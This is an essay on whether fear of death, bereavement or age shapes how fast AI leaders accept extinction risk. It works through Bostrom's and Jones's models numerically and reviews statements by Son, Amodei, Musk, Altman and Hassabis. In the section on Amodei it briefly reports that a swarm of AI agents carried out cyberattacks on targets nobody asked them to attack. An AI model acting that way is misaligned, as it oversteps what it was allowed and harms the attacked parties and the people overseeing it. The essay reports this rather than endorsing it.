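Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, found that experiencing danger early in life can make people either more or less willing to take risks. They identified the birthplaces of 1,508 American chief executives and counted the deaths there from earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and other natural disasters while each executive was between 5 and 15.

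Executives who grew up in places where disasters killed a moderate number of people ran companies with 3.4% more debt relative to their size than executives from places with no such deaths. They also held less cash and made more acquisitions, and their companies were more likely to go bankrupt. Executives from places with an extreme number of deaths had 3.7% less debt and were also more cautious in the other respects. Bernile and colleagues suggest that children who come through a disaster without seeing its worst effects learn that danger is survivable, while those who see many deaths learn the opposite.

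Bernile and colleagues knew only where and when each executive was born, so they could not confirm that the executives had lived through these disasters. But the pattern disappeared when they assigned birthplaces at random, as it should if the disasters mattered, and it held when they compared executives with others who had grown up in neighbouring, unaffected counties. Company policies also shifted when a new chief executive with a different childhood took over. They acknowledge that boards wanting a change of direction may have picked executives to suit, in which case childhood would explain the choice of executive more than the company's policies.

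The European's *CEOs who endured childhood disasters show greater appetite for risky debt* describes a later paper in *The Financial Review*, which found that chief executives who had endured the worst disasters were the most inclined to borrow from the public, for instance by selling bonds, instead of from banks. The researchers interpret this as an appetite for risk, but the preference was stronger where banks imposed especially strict conditions and where the chief executive had more control over the board. These executives may have wanted freedom from their lenders at least as much as they wanted risk.

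Research on violence is similarly divided, though the studies Chen and colleagues review concern generosity, not risk. In one, people exposed to violence were more altruistic towards their neighbours, while in another, restaurant customers near the site of a recent mass shooting tipped strangers less.

### Fear, grief, distraction or new priorities?

Each of the studies of adults found a change after a death, an illness or a birthday. The cause is harder to establish, because the death of someone close affects an executive in many ways besides reminding them of their own mortality.

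**A disrupted board.** When a director dies, the company loses their knowledge and contacts, which might be enough to reduce acquisitions. Shi and colleagues tested this by studying chief executives who also sat on the board of a second company, where an independent director had died. These executives made few acquisitions at their own company afterwards, although its board was intact. A gap on the company's own board also would not easily explain Chen and colleagues' finding about nonprofit boards.

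In *Climate Boards*, Kim, Minton and Williamson (2025) studied directors who had previously worked in places hit by very destructive natural disasters. Companies with more of these directors emitted less greenhouse gas. When one of these directors died, direct emissions rose, most likely because the board had lost someone who cared about emissions. The effect did not appear among directors on finance and risk committees, so Kim and colleagues think the disasters had made directors more concerned for other people but not more worried about risks to the company.

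Distraction, such as having to arrange a funeral or sell a parent's house, does not seem to explain these changes. Of the fund managers' bereavements that Liu and colleagues could check, only 18% led to a house sale, and only 7% led to one that took more than a year. Chief executives held as many earnings calls and gave as many press interviews as before. Executives with young children did not react more strongly, as they might have if executives were choosing to spend more time at home. Inheritance is also an unlikely explanation, because a typical parent's house was worth less than a tenth of a chief executive's annual pay.

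**Grief** is much harder to rule out as an explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute their results to emotion, and suggest that a parent's death makes people anxious about their own lives. Unexpected deaths had a larger effect, which fits this suggestion, but they are also sadder. The duration of the effects is a little more informative. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How grief at work impacts CEOs (and their management forecasts)*, a researcher says that a colleague's death biases chief executives' forecasts for about a year, which he compares with the usual course of grief. The fall in acquisitions after a parent's death lasted at least three years. This could be because people grieve much longer for a parent, which is likely, or because something more permanent changed.

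Shi and colleagues favour the explanation that a colleague's death changes a chief executive's priorities. According to the theory of post-traumatic growth, people who confront death often decide that wealth and status matter less than they had thought. Large acquisitions tend to bring a chief executive both, so someone who has stopped caring about them has less reason to make any. Terror management theory predicts almost the opposite, since an executive who is proud of making big deals should make more of them after a colleague dies. On average, executives made fewer. Some who were proud of their deals may still have made more, but nobody had recorded what the executives were proud of.

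To separate fear from these rival explanations, researchers would need a control like the dental-pain condition. They could compare companies that suddenly lost a director to a heart attack with companies that lost one just as suddenly to a scandal or a better job. Asking the executives about their fear of death before and after the loss would be even better, but few chief executives would agree to it.

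Words about death can affect investors without frightening them much. *Study: When CEOs mention death, investors pay attention* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes how researchers showed chief executives' statements to 600 people and analysed thousands of earnings calls. When executives combined talk of success with words about death, trading volume rose by about 3% and investors became less negative. The researchers attribute this partly to mortality salience, or awareness of one's own death. But they counted phrases such as "dead wrong", which are unlikely to remind many investors of their own death, and they also emphasise that unexpected language gets attention. The study measured how investors reacted to a company and did not test whether they became more willing to take risks.

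### How similar are AI companies?

Overall, the evidence suggests that executives and investors become more financially cautious when they lose someone close as adults. The main evidence for greater risk-taking concerns disasters in childhood, so we can learn little from it about how a leader would react to a death this year. But almost all of the evidence comes from established American companies and funds, whose leaders differ from the heads of the main AI companies in several ways.

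Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both helped to found the companies they run, whereas founders ran only 11% of the largest listed American companies in the sample used in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009). The founder-run companies spent more on research and equipment than the others. A founder may also have more freedom to act on a change of heart. The effect was stronger at funds with a single manager, which suggests that bereavement matters more when one person makes the decisions. A founder who dominates the company should therefore be more affected than one who has to persuade a board. But a founder may find it harder than a hired executive to decide that the company matters less.

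*CEO's Age and the Performance of Closely Held Firms* (Belenzon, Shamshur and Zarutskie, 2019) provides the closest evidence on this kind of control. It covers private, owner-managed companies in three Western European countries. As the owners aged, their companies invested less and grew more slowly, but were more likely to survive. This too is a move towards caution, although older owners have many reasons for it besides fear, including already having enough money.

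A larger problem is that being careful with a company's money can be different from being careful with a dangerous technology. If a bereaved AI leader cut capital spending, the company would build fewer data centres and probably train its models more slowly. Cutting research might mean cutting safety work. Buying fewer companies would hardly affect the speed of AI.

The fund managers are an even clearer warning against assuming that a more cautious AI leader would slow down. They became cautious by copying their competitors, because a manager who does what everyone else does is less likely to fall far behind. An AI leader who reacted the same way would try to match rival companies' pace. If those companies were racing, the cautious choice for the leader's own company would be to race as well.

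## When is it rational for someone with fewer years left to accept more AI risk?

A self-interested person with fewer years left should accept more AI risk than a younger one if superintelligence would greatly extend their life and they might die waiting for it to become safer. How much more depends on assumptions about medicine and safety research that nobody can check yet. A launch date that suits one older person could also be bad for almost everyone else.

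### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out when people alive today would gain from superintelligence despite the danger. Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, still takes that risk seriously. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

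Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the future generations who would never be born do not count as a further loss.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

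(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This break-even point is based only on years of life, and it depends heavily on the assumption that AI would cure ageing. If AI added just 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

Age has little effect on the break-even risk if AI would give people 1,400 years of life, but a large effect if it would add only 20. Someone with 15 years left would break even at a risk of about 99% in the first case. In the second, they would break even at 1 − 15/35 ≈ 57%, compared with 33% for someone with 40 years left.

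### How long would each person wait?

A company can almost always choose between launching an AI system now, waiting while researchers make it safer, and never launching it. A self-interested person therefore has to decide how long to wait.

Bostrom's simplest timing model uses the mortality hazard, a person's chance of dying per year at a given time. This hazard is m0 before launch and m1 after a successful launch. If the hazard stays constant, expected remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to m0 = 0.025. The model assumes that launching today would kill everyone with probability p, and that safety work reduces this risk at a continuous rate k.

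Launching now gives the person (1 − p)/m1 expected years. Suppose they wait a little longer, for a time dt. They gain dt years of ordinary life, and the lower risk is worth another kp·dt/m1 years. But with probability m0·dt they die before the launch and lose the (1 − p)/m1 years it would have given them. They should stop waiting when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

1 + kp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1.

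Multiplying by m1 and solving for p gives the risk at which they should launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

If the risk starts at p0, it takes (1/k) × ln(p0/p*) years to fall to p*. If it is already below p*, they should launch at once.

Now suppose that the initial risk is 50%, that k = 0.2 (a fall of about 18% a year), and that m1 = 1/1,400. For someone with 40 expected years left,

p* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.2) ≈ 11%, after a wait of about 7.7 years.

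For someone with 15 years left, m0 is 1/15, or about 0.067, so

p* = (0.067 − 0.0007)/(0.067 + 0.2) ≈ 25%, after about 3.5 years.

The older person would therefore accept more than twice the risk. Someone with 60 years left would wait 9.6 years and accept a 7% risk, while someone with five years left would launch within a week and accept a risk of almost 50%.

The difference also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk:

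| Yearly fall in risk | With 40 years left | With 15 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launches now at 50% risk | Launches now at 50% risk |
| 5% | Waits 8.8 years, accepts 32% | Launches now at 50% risk |
| 18% | Waits 7.7 years, accepts 11% | Waits 3.5 years, accepts 25% |
| 50% | Waits 3.9 years, accepts 3% | Waits 2.5 years, accepts 9% |
| 90% | Waits 1.7 years, accepts 1% | Waits 1.3 years, accepts 3% |

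Bostrom points out that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, there is soon little risk left to remove. The two people disagree most when progress is slow but still useful. At 5% a year, the person with 40 years left would wait almost nine years, while the older person would not wait at all.

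### What the simple calculation leaves out

This example is simpler than the models in Bostrom's paper because it counts all years of life equally. Bostrom discounts future years, typically by 3% a year, so a year counts for less the further away it is. He also supposes that life after a successful launch might be twice as good. He allows each extra year to add less value, since ten more years probably matter more to someone expecting 30 than to someone expecting 1,390. With the figure he takes from health economics for this last effect, a person would accept a coin flip between instant death and a longer life only if winning multiplied their remaining years by at least about 2.6.

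Adding these assumptions one at a time changes the example as follows:

| What the calculation includes | With 40 years left | With 15 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Waits 7.7 years, accepts 11% | Waits 3.5 years, accepts 25% |
| Also a 3% discount | Waits 8.3 years, accepts 10% | Waits 4.1 years, accepts 22% |
| Also life twice as good afterwards | Waits 5.8 years, accepts 16% | Waits 3.0 years, accepts 27% |
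| Also diminishing value of extra years | Waits 6.8 years, accepts 13% | Waits 4.0 years, accepts 22% |

None of this changes the waiting times much. Discounting has a far larger effect on the choice between now and never. For someone with 40 years left, a 3% rate lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they hardly count.

The constant mortality hazard is a more serious weakness. It gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying next year, but 170,000 deaths a day in a population of eight billion is only about 0.8% a year, because people with decades left mostly die in old age. The formula's launch decision depends on how likely someone is to die soon, so using 0.8% with the other numbers from the first example gives a wait of about 13 years and a final risk of 3%. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because people's chance of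 dying rises as they age. Even so, a healthy executive of 50 has much less reason to hurry than the simple example suggests, though this correction doesn't apply to one with a terminal diagnosis.

A leader's expectations about medicine matter too. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each person's life, the person with 40 years left would wait 13 years and accept a 4% risk, while the person with 15 would wait just over six years and accept a 14% risk. The older person also has to assume treatments would arrive soon after launch, since a cure that took another decade to develop and distribute might come too late.

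### A short pause at the end

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the time before developers can build a superintelligent system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system exists, because researchers could then study it and use it in their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and then pausing for months or a few years.

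On Bostrom's account, a pause before training a model, like the six weeks that Anthropic announced, would usually improve safety less than an equally long pause before deploying a finished superintelligence. This assumes a burst of safety progress once the system is finished, which Bostrom finds plausible but has not measured. The later pause also requires developers to keep a dangerous system contained while they study it, and to delay its release when competitors may be close behind.

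Bostrom also models a developer who uses safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. The developer launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A self-interested leader of any age should welcome informative tests, because a system that kills everyone would kill the leader too.

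He also worries that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful companies or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### Illness, grandchildren and better medicine

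Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose. The old and sick are also less able to wait for the risk to fall. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date for society as a whole moves earlier.

He considers the objection that someone aged about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years. If that were right, the best launch date would be considerably later. He replies that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old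 people value staying alive, but people so reluctant to give up a month might also refuse a 25% chance of losing everything they have left.

Love for younger relatives can offset an older person's selfish reason to hurry. Suppose the person with 15 years left in the first example cares as much about a grandchild with 70 years left as about themselves. The launch date that maximizes their combined expected years is then about six years away instead of 3.5, and the risk at launch falls from 25% to 15%. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across the whole population, because younger people love parents and grandparents who have few years left. They may not cancel out for a particular leader, who may have grandchildren but no living parents.

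Better medicine without superintelligence would justify longer waits. If a new treatment gave the person with 15 years left another 25, they would have the same reason to wait as the person with 40. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. In the simple formula, if medicine made m0 as low as m1, a self-interested person would accept no risk. Bostrom adds that they might still want to launch eventually if they expected superintelligence to make life much better.

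### Growth compared with longer life

Bostrom's assumptions are unusual, but an economist using a different model found that longer life has a similar effect. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, which Jones represents with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. If γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. In one of his models, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking both if AI only raises growth and if it also halves the mortality rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

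| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk with growth alone | With growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7% or 3% respectively, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do anyone. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying. He discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the mortality rate, so halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. This justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25% before counting any growth, which explains most of the increase in the last column.

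Many AI leaders are already rich, and Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. So if a wealthy executive has a selfish reason to accept a large risk of extinction, it is more likely to be the hope of a longer life than of more money.

Jones's model includes people born later, so it does not take a person-affecting view. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI leads to infinite consumption without reducing mortality, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

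That second result is hard to accept as advice. Jones notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI while safety improves, which is the focus of Bostrom's paper.

### Future people and present preferences

Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly accept its arithmetic but object to whose interests it counts. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone, because a generation that cares only about itself has no reason to preserve anything for the next one.

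Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He compares it to one group in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each have some influence, and thinks it is worth working out how that group would vote. His earlier papers concentrated on future generations instead. He also argued that governments behave more as if they want to benefit current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction, which seems right. Even a modest concern for the future would be a reason to wait longer than would be best on purely selfish grounds, because near that point extra delay does little harm and the risk keeps falling.

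The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's paper neglects what existing people want. They may want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years doesn't directly measure any of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said his paper covers concern for relatives, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not yet done.

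In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström predicts that if you asked an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. They would think the question was crazy. He offers no survey to support this, though it would be easy to test. A commenter defending Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. That finding does not contradict Häggström's prediction, because people who don't think extinction is uniquely bad can still refuse to risk dying in it.

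### Who consents to the operation?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery also overlooks consent, since surgeons normally need the patient's permission. An AI company that launched superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless but asks first, while AI companies have hardly asked anyone.

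Häggström wants democratically legitimate collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He does not think every person should have a veto, since this would in effect ban any project that affects many people. In his later essay, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold such a vote, so in practice his condition would rule out launching superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

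He also warns against setting an acceptable risk separately for each model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If each company instead accepted a 2% chance for each new release, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35).

Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to analyse the options. He added that the processes determining the outcome will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them. A defender of speed could also point out that people who die during a pause never consented to it. These are reasonable replies to the charge that nobody should do the calculation, but they do not give an individual executive the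 right to act on the result for everyone else, and Bostrom does not claim that they do.

### Reasoned self-interest and bias

The calculation helps to distinguish a selfish preference for speed from a bias caused by fear. A biased leader makes a choice that is worse by their own values, given the evidence they have. Suppose the evidence supports an initial risk of 50%, but a leader with 15 years left is so anxious to be saved that they persuade themselves it is 25%. In the first example, they would launch almost immediately and have 700 expected years, compared with about 836 if they had waited 3.5 years.

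The effects that terror management researchers look for would be biases in this sense, because writing about one's own death provides no new information about AI. A new diagnosis can also frighten a leader, but it is evidence that they may have less time, so a change of mind afterwards could be reasonable. Someone acting on the calculation should also respond to facts unrelated to death, such as evidence that safety research has sped up.

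In practice, one person can have both motives. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage leaders who already want to move fast, since intelligence doesn't protect against motivated reasoning. With an initial risk of 50%, a leader can get anything from an immediate launch to a 13-year wait out of Bostrom's model by choosing different assumptions about ageing, mortality and safety progress. A leader who presents such a calculation may still be biased, particularly if every uncertain assumption favours speed.

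Even a leader who reasons perfectly may want to launch sooner than is good for the public. In the first example, such a leader with 15 years left would launch about four years earlier than suits someone with 40. This would raise the risk of killing everyone from 11% to 25%, which adds about 1.1 billion expected deaths. At the current rate, about 260 million people would die of all causes during those four years. So even if we ignore future generations and assume the earlier launch would save all of those people, it would cause far more expected deaths than it prevented. A leader may also expect more profit, glory or power from a successful launch than other people would get, which is another selfish reason for speed.

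Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may keep postponing deployment at the expense of people who cannot wait. A leader with 60 years left to live would wait about two years longer than someone with 40, and six years longer than someone with 15.

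## What have AI leaders said about their own mortality?

Two people with a large influence on the speed of AI have talked publicly about death in connection with their work, and they disagree about how fast AI should advance. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has described crying over how little of his life was left, and is spending heavily to bring about superintelligence. Dario Amodei lost his father to a disease that became curable soon afterwards, has survived cancer, and wants AI companies to slow down. The evidence about other leaders is mostly weaker, including investments in longevity, stories about unnamed insiders, and a critic's theory about what drives Silicon Valley.

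### Son and Amodei

At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, Son said that two years earlier he had felt old, with the "rest of my life" limited and nothing achieved, and had "cried so hard" (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). He had since concluded that he was born to create artificial superintelligence, which he expects to be 10,000 times smarter than the cleverest human. He described all his earlier investments as a warm-up for it.

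SoftBank's losses at the time may also explain the tears. Its main fund had lost a record $27 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2022, and it lost $32 billion in the next. An investor in his sixties could well feel that he had achieved nothing after such losses, even if he wasn't unusually afraid of dying.

Son returned to the subject of time at SoftBank's annual meeting on June 24, 2026. The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026) reports that Son, then 68, asked shareholders for another 10 or 15 years to pursue superintelligence. SoftBank has put about $64.6 billion into OpenAI, some of it borrowed, and owns around 13% of the company, so his impatience could affect how much money is available for AI. A founder who needs patient shareholders has a reason to talk about his life's mission whether or not he fears death, so it matters here whether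 such talk is conviction or salesmanship, although The Next Web remarks that it hardly matters in Son's case.

Son's words fit a wish for a legacy better than a wish to live long enough for a cure. He talks about what he will have done with his life, and he expects the technological shift to last 50 to 100 years, longer than he is likely to live. If he mainly hoped that AI would keep him alive, he would probably concentrate on medicine. He did put $200 million into a medical-data company in 2024, but the opportunities he described to shareholders that June included self-driving cars, robots and data centres.

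Amodei's account begins with the death of his father, Riccardo, in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Big Technology (2025) reports that Amodei then switched his graduate studies from theoretical physics to biology, and that within four years a breakthrough turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, said his father might still be alive if science had moved a little faster.

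A loss like that is an obvious argument for speed, and Amodei used it as one in the same interview. He said he got "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because his father had died a few years before a cure was found. But a little over a year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He mentions his father again in the opening paragraph, and adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He writes that he feels the urgency personally, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

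Amodei's father died almost twenty years before Amodei came to favour slowing down, so the death can't explain the change. The reasons he gives are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. His cancer could be a third reason if he had it between the interview and the essay, but he doesn't say when he had it. In his November essay, he writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected him and his family, which suggests that he was ill long before he worked on AI.

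*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the death of Dario Amodei's father as a source of both Amodei's urgency about AI and his warnings about its risks. Amodei may experience it that way, but if the same loss can explain both haste and caution, knowing about it doesn't help us predict which he will choose.

Son and Amodei could also differ about speed even if neither fears death. Amodei is in his early forties and Son in his late sixties, so on Bostrom's model, calculation alone would make Son more impatient. But neither has said he weighed his remaining years against the risk. Amodei also asks for much less time than the model would give him, since he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

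Amodei's beliefs about the danger probably matter more than his age. He thinks careful work makes disaster less likely, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice. Anyone who believes that care reduces the risk has a reason to wait, however they feel about dying. Daniel and The Next Web quote nothing from Son about the danger, so we can't tell whether he disagrees with Amodei about it or just gives it less weight.

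### Musk, Altman and Hassabis

In a livestream on July 9, 2025, launching his company xAI's Grok 4 model, Elon Musk asked whether AI far smarter than people would be good or bad for humanity. He said it would most likely be good, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) includes xAI's link to the recording. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) and Scientific American (2025) quote the same words.

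Musk's remark is odd evidence for a fear of death, since someone whose main worry was dying would get little comfort from being present at a catastrophe that might kill him. It sounds more like curiosity, or resignation to something he thought he couldn't stop. Buntz notes that two years earlier Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Musk has also denied being afraid of death. NDTV's *Not Afraid Of Dying, It Would Come As A Relief* quotes him as telling Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, in 2022 that death would be a relief. In the same interview, according to Fox Business' *'Lonely' Elon Musk says humans shouldn't live longer, they will 'asphyxiate' society*, he argued against trying to make people live much longer, saying that most people never change their minds, so society would be stuck with old ideas.

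By January 2026 Musk was saying that ageing would not be particularly hard to solve. But *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was still uneasy about how longer lives would affect society, and contrasts him with other billionaires who have put millions into longevity companies. His denial of fear doesn't settle the question, but his reluctance to fund longevity research is at least consistent with it.

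Sam Altman is one of the billionaires who have funded anti-ageing research. Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan, announced in 2022 that it had $180 million but did not say who provided it. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that the entire sum came from Altman. Fortune (2023) dated the investment to 2021 and called it one of the largest by an individual in an anti-ageing start-up. Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising another $1 billion, some of it from Altman, to test three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

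Wealthy people in technology invest in longevity whether or not they run AI companies. In The Information, Marcus describes NewLimit, which was co-founded by the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and has raised more than $200 million from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. Jeff Bezos has reportedly helped fund Altos Labs, which has $3 billion. These investors may be afraid of dying, but they may also expect to make money or want to reduce suffering, which is Retro's stated goal.

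Better medicine makes it easier to wait for AI, so investing in longevity doesn't imply a preference for faster AI either. Under the assumptions of the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, someone whose remaining life expectancy rose from 40 years to 50 would wait 8.7 years instead of 7.7, and would accept a 9% risk instead of 11%. So if Retro succeeds, self-interest should make Altman slightly more patient about AI.

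Altman had a much more direct reminder of death in April 2026. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at Altman's home. The suspect had recently written about fears that AI would cause human extinction. Altman wrote afterwards that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and Fortune (2026) describes him as expressing some empathy for people with anti-AI views. Strong worldview defence might have made him harsher towards critics of AI, but his public statement may not reflect his private feelings. OpenAI slowed some of its work four months later, but a security incident had happened in the meantime, so there is no good reason to attribute the slowdown to the attack.

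Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Time magazine that he wanted to understand the biggest questions in physics and philosophy, and thought building AI would be the fastest way to answer some of them. This reason for wanting AI soon has nothing to do with death. When an interviewer asked him about it at the TED conference in 2024, he traced it to his childhood love of physics, according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

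TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes creating artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) as Hassabis's life's goal. He may have compromised on military use to pursue it. When he joined Google, the company promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, but it now sells that AI to armed forces. His decision to stay could reflect a desire for a legacy, but he might also have stayed out of scientific curiosity, wanting Google's computing power for his research.

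### Stories from private conversations

The most alarming reports are secondhand. In November 2025, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who warns about the dangers of AI, appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. Harris said that a friend had interviewed many people at the very top of the AI companies about why they were building the technology (transcript in The Singju Post, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025).

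The friend reported that, when pressed, many of them said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this would be good. They had an emotional desire to meet an entity more intelligent than any they had encountered, and some sense that they would be part of it. They also felt that they would "die either way", so they preferred to start the fire and see what happened.

These are the friend's words, and the account includes no insider's own statement about death. The phrase could also mean two things. If the insiders meant that they would eventually die of old age, they may see AI as a gamble worth taking with the years they have left. But they may have meant that someone else would build dangerous AI if they didn't, which is an argument about competition that would make sense even to someone with no particular fear of ageing or illness.

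Harris also told Bartlett about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. Asked to imagine a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone and an 80% chance of utopia, this person reportedly said he would "clearly accelerate". Bartlett replied that a friend had described an almost identical conversation with the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Harris and Bartlett may have heard about the same conversation, so Bartlett's story may not be independent confirmation.

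If the report is accurate, the co-founder has a high risk tolerance, but he didn't mention his own death. Harris said separately that some leaders think AI could reverse ageing and let them live forever, but he didn't name them or say how he knew. The hypothetical question also left out the option of waiting. In the earlier example, someone with 40 years left who faced a 20% risk would do best to wait about three years for the risk to fall, while someone with 15 years left would go ahead immediately.

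Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's fixation on death and the apocalypse* (2023) reports that, according to an investor friend, Altman became even more fixated on delaying death when his father died in 2018. This is better evidence than a rumour about an unnamed founder because the friend knew Altman, but it is still one person's impression of another's state of mind.

The following table counts each person who passed on a story before it became public as one step.

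| Story | Who passed it on | Steps from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders feel they will "die either way" | Harris's friend, then Harris | 2 |
| A co-founder would accept a 20% chance of extinction | Harris, possibly after hearing it from someone else | At least 1 |
| A founder said almost the same thing | Bartlett's friend, then Bartlett | 2 |
| Some company heads think the chance of disaster is well above 5%, but feel caught in a race | Another friend of Bartlett's, then Bartlett | 2 |
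| Altman became more fixated on delaying death | An investor friend, then Business Insider | 2 |

Nobody can check the private remarks against a recording, and stories can change each time they are passed on. One of Harris's own quotations may be an example. He told Bartlett that Musk had said in an interview with Joe Rogan that he would prefer to be there if everything went off the rails. This closely resembles Musk's remark at the Grok 4 launch livestream, but omits his view that AI would most likely be good. Musk may have said something similar to Rogan, but if Harris was remembering the livestream, he had changed both the setting and the tone of a public remark in less than five months.

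### Is the whole vision driven by fear of death?

Adam Becker, a science journalist and trained physicist, makes a broader argument in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Truthdig's review, *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, says he regards Silicon Valley's promises of space colonies, digital immortality and limitless wealth as a sales pitch "driven by the primordial fear of death". A repost of the review, Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, includes his line "Hasten the Singularity, and you can ignore death itself". The Singularity is a predicted point when rapid AI improvement transforms human life.

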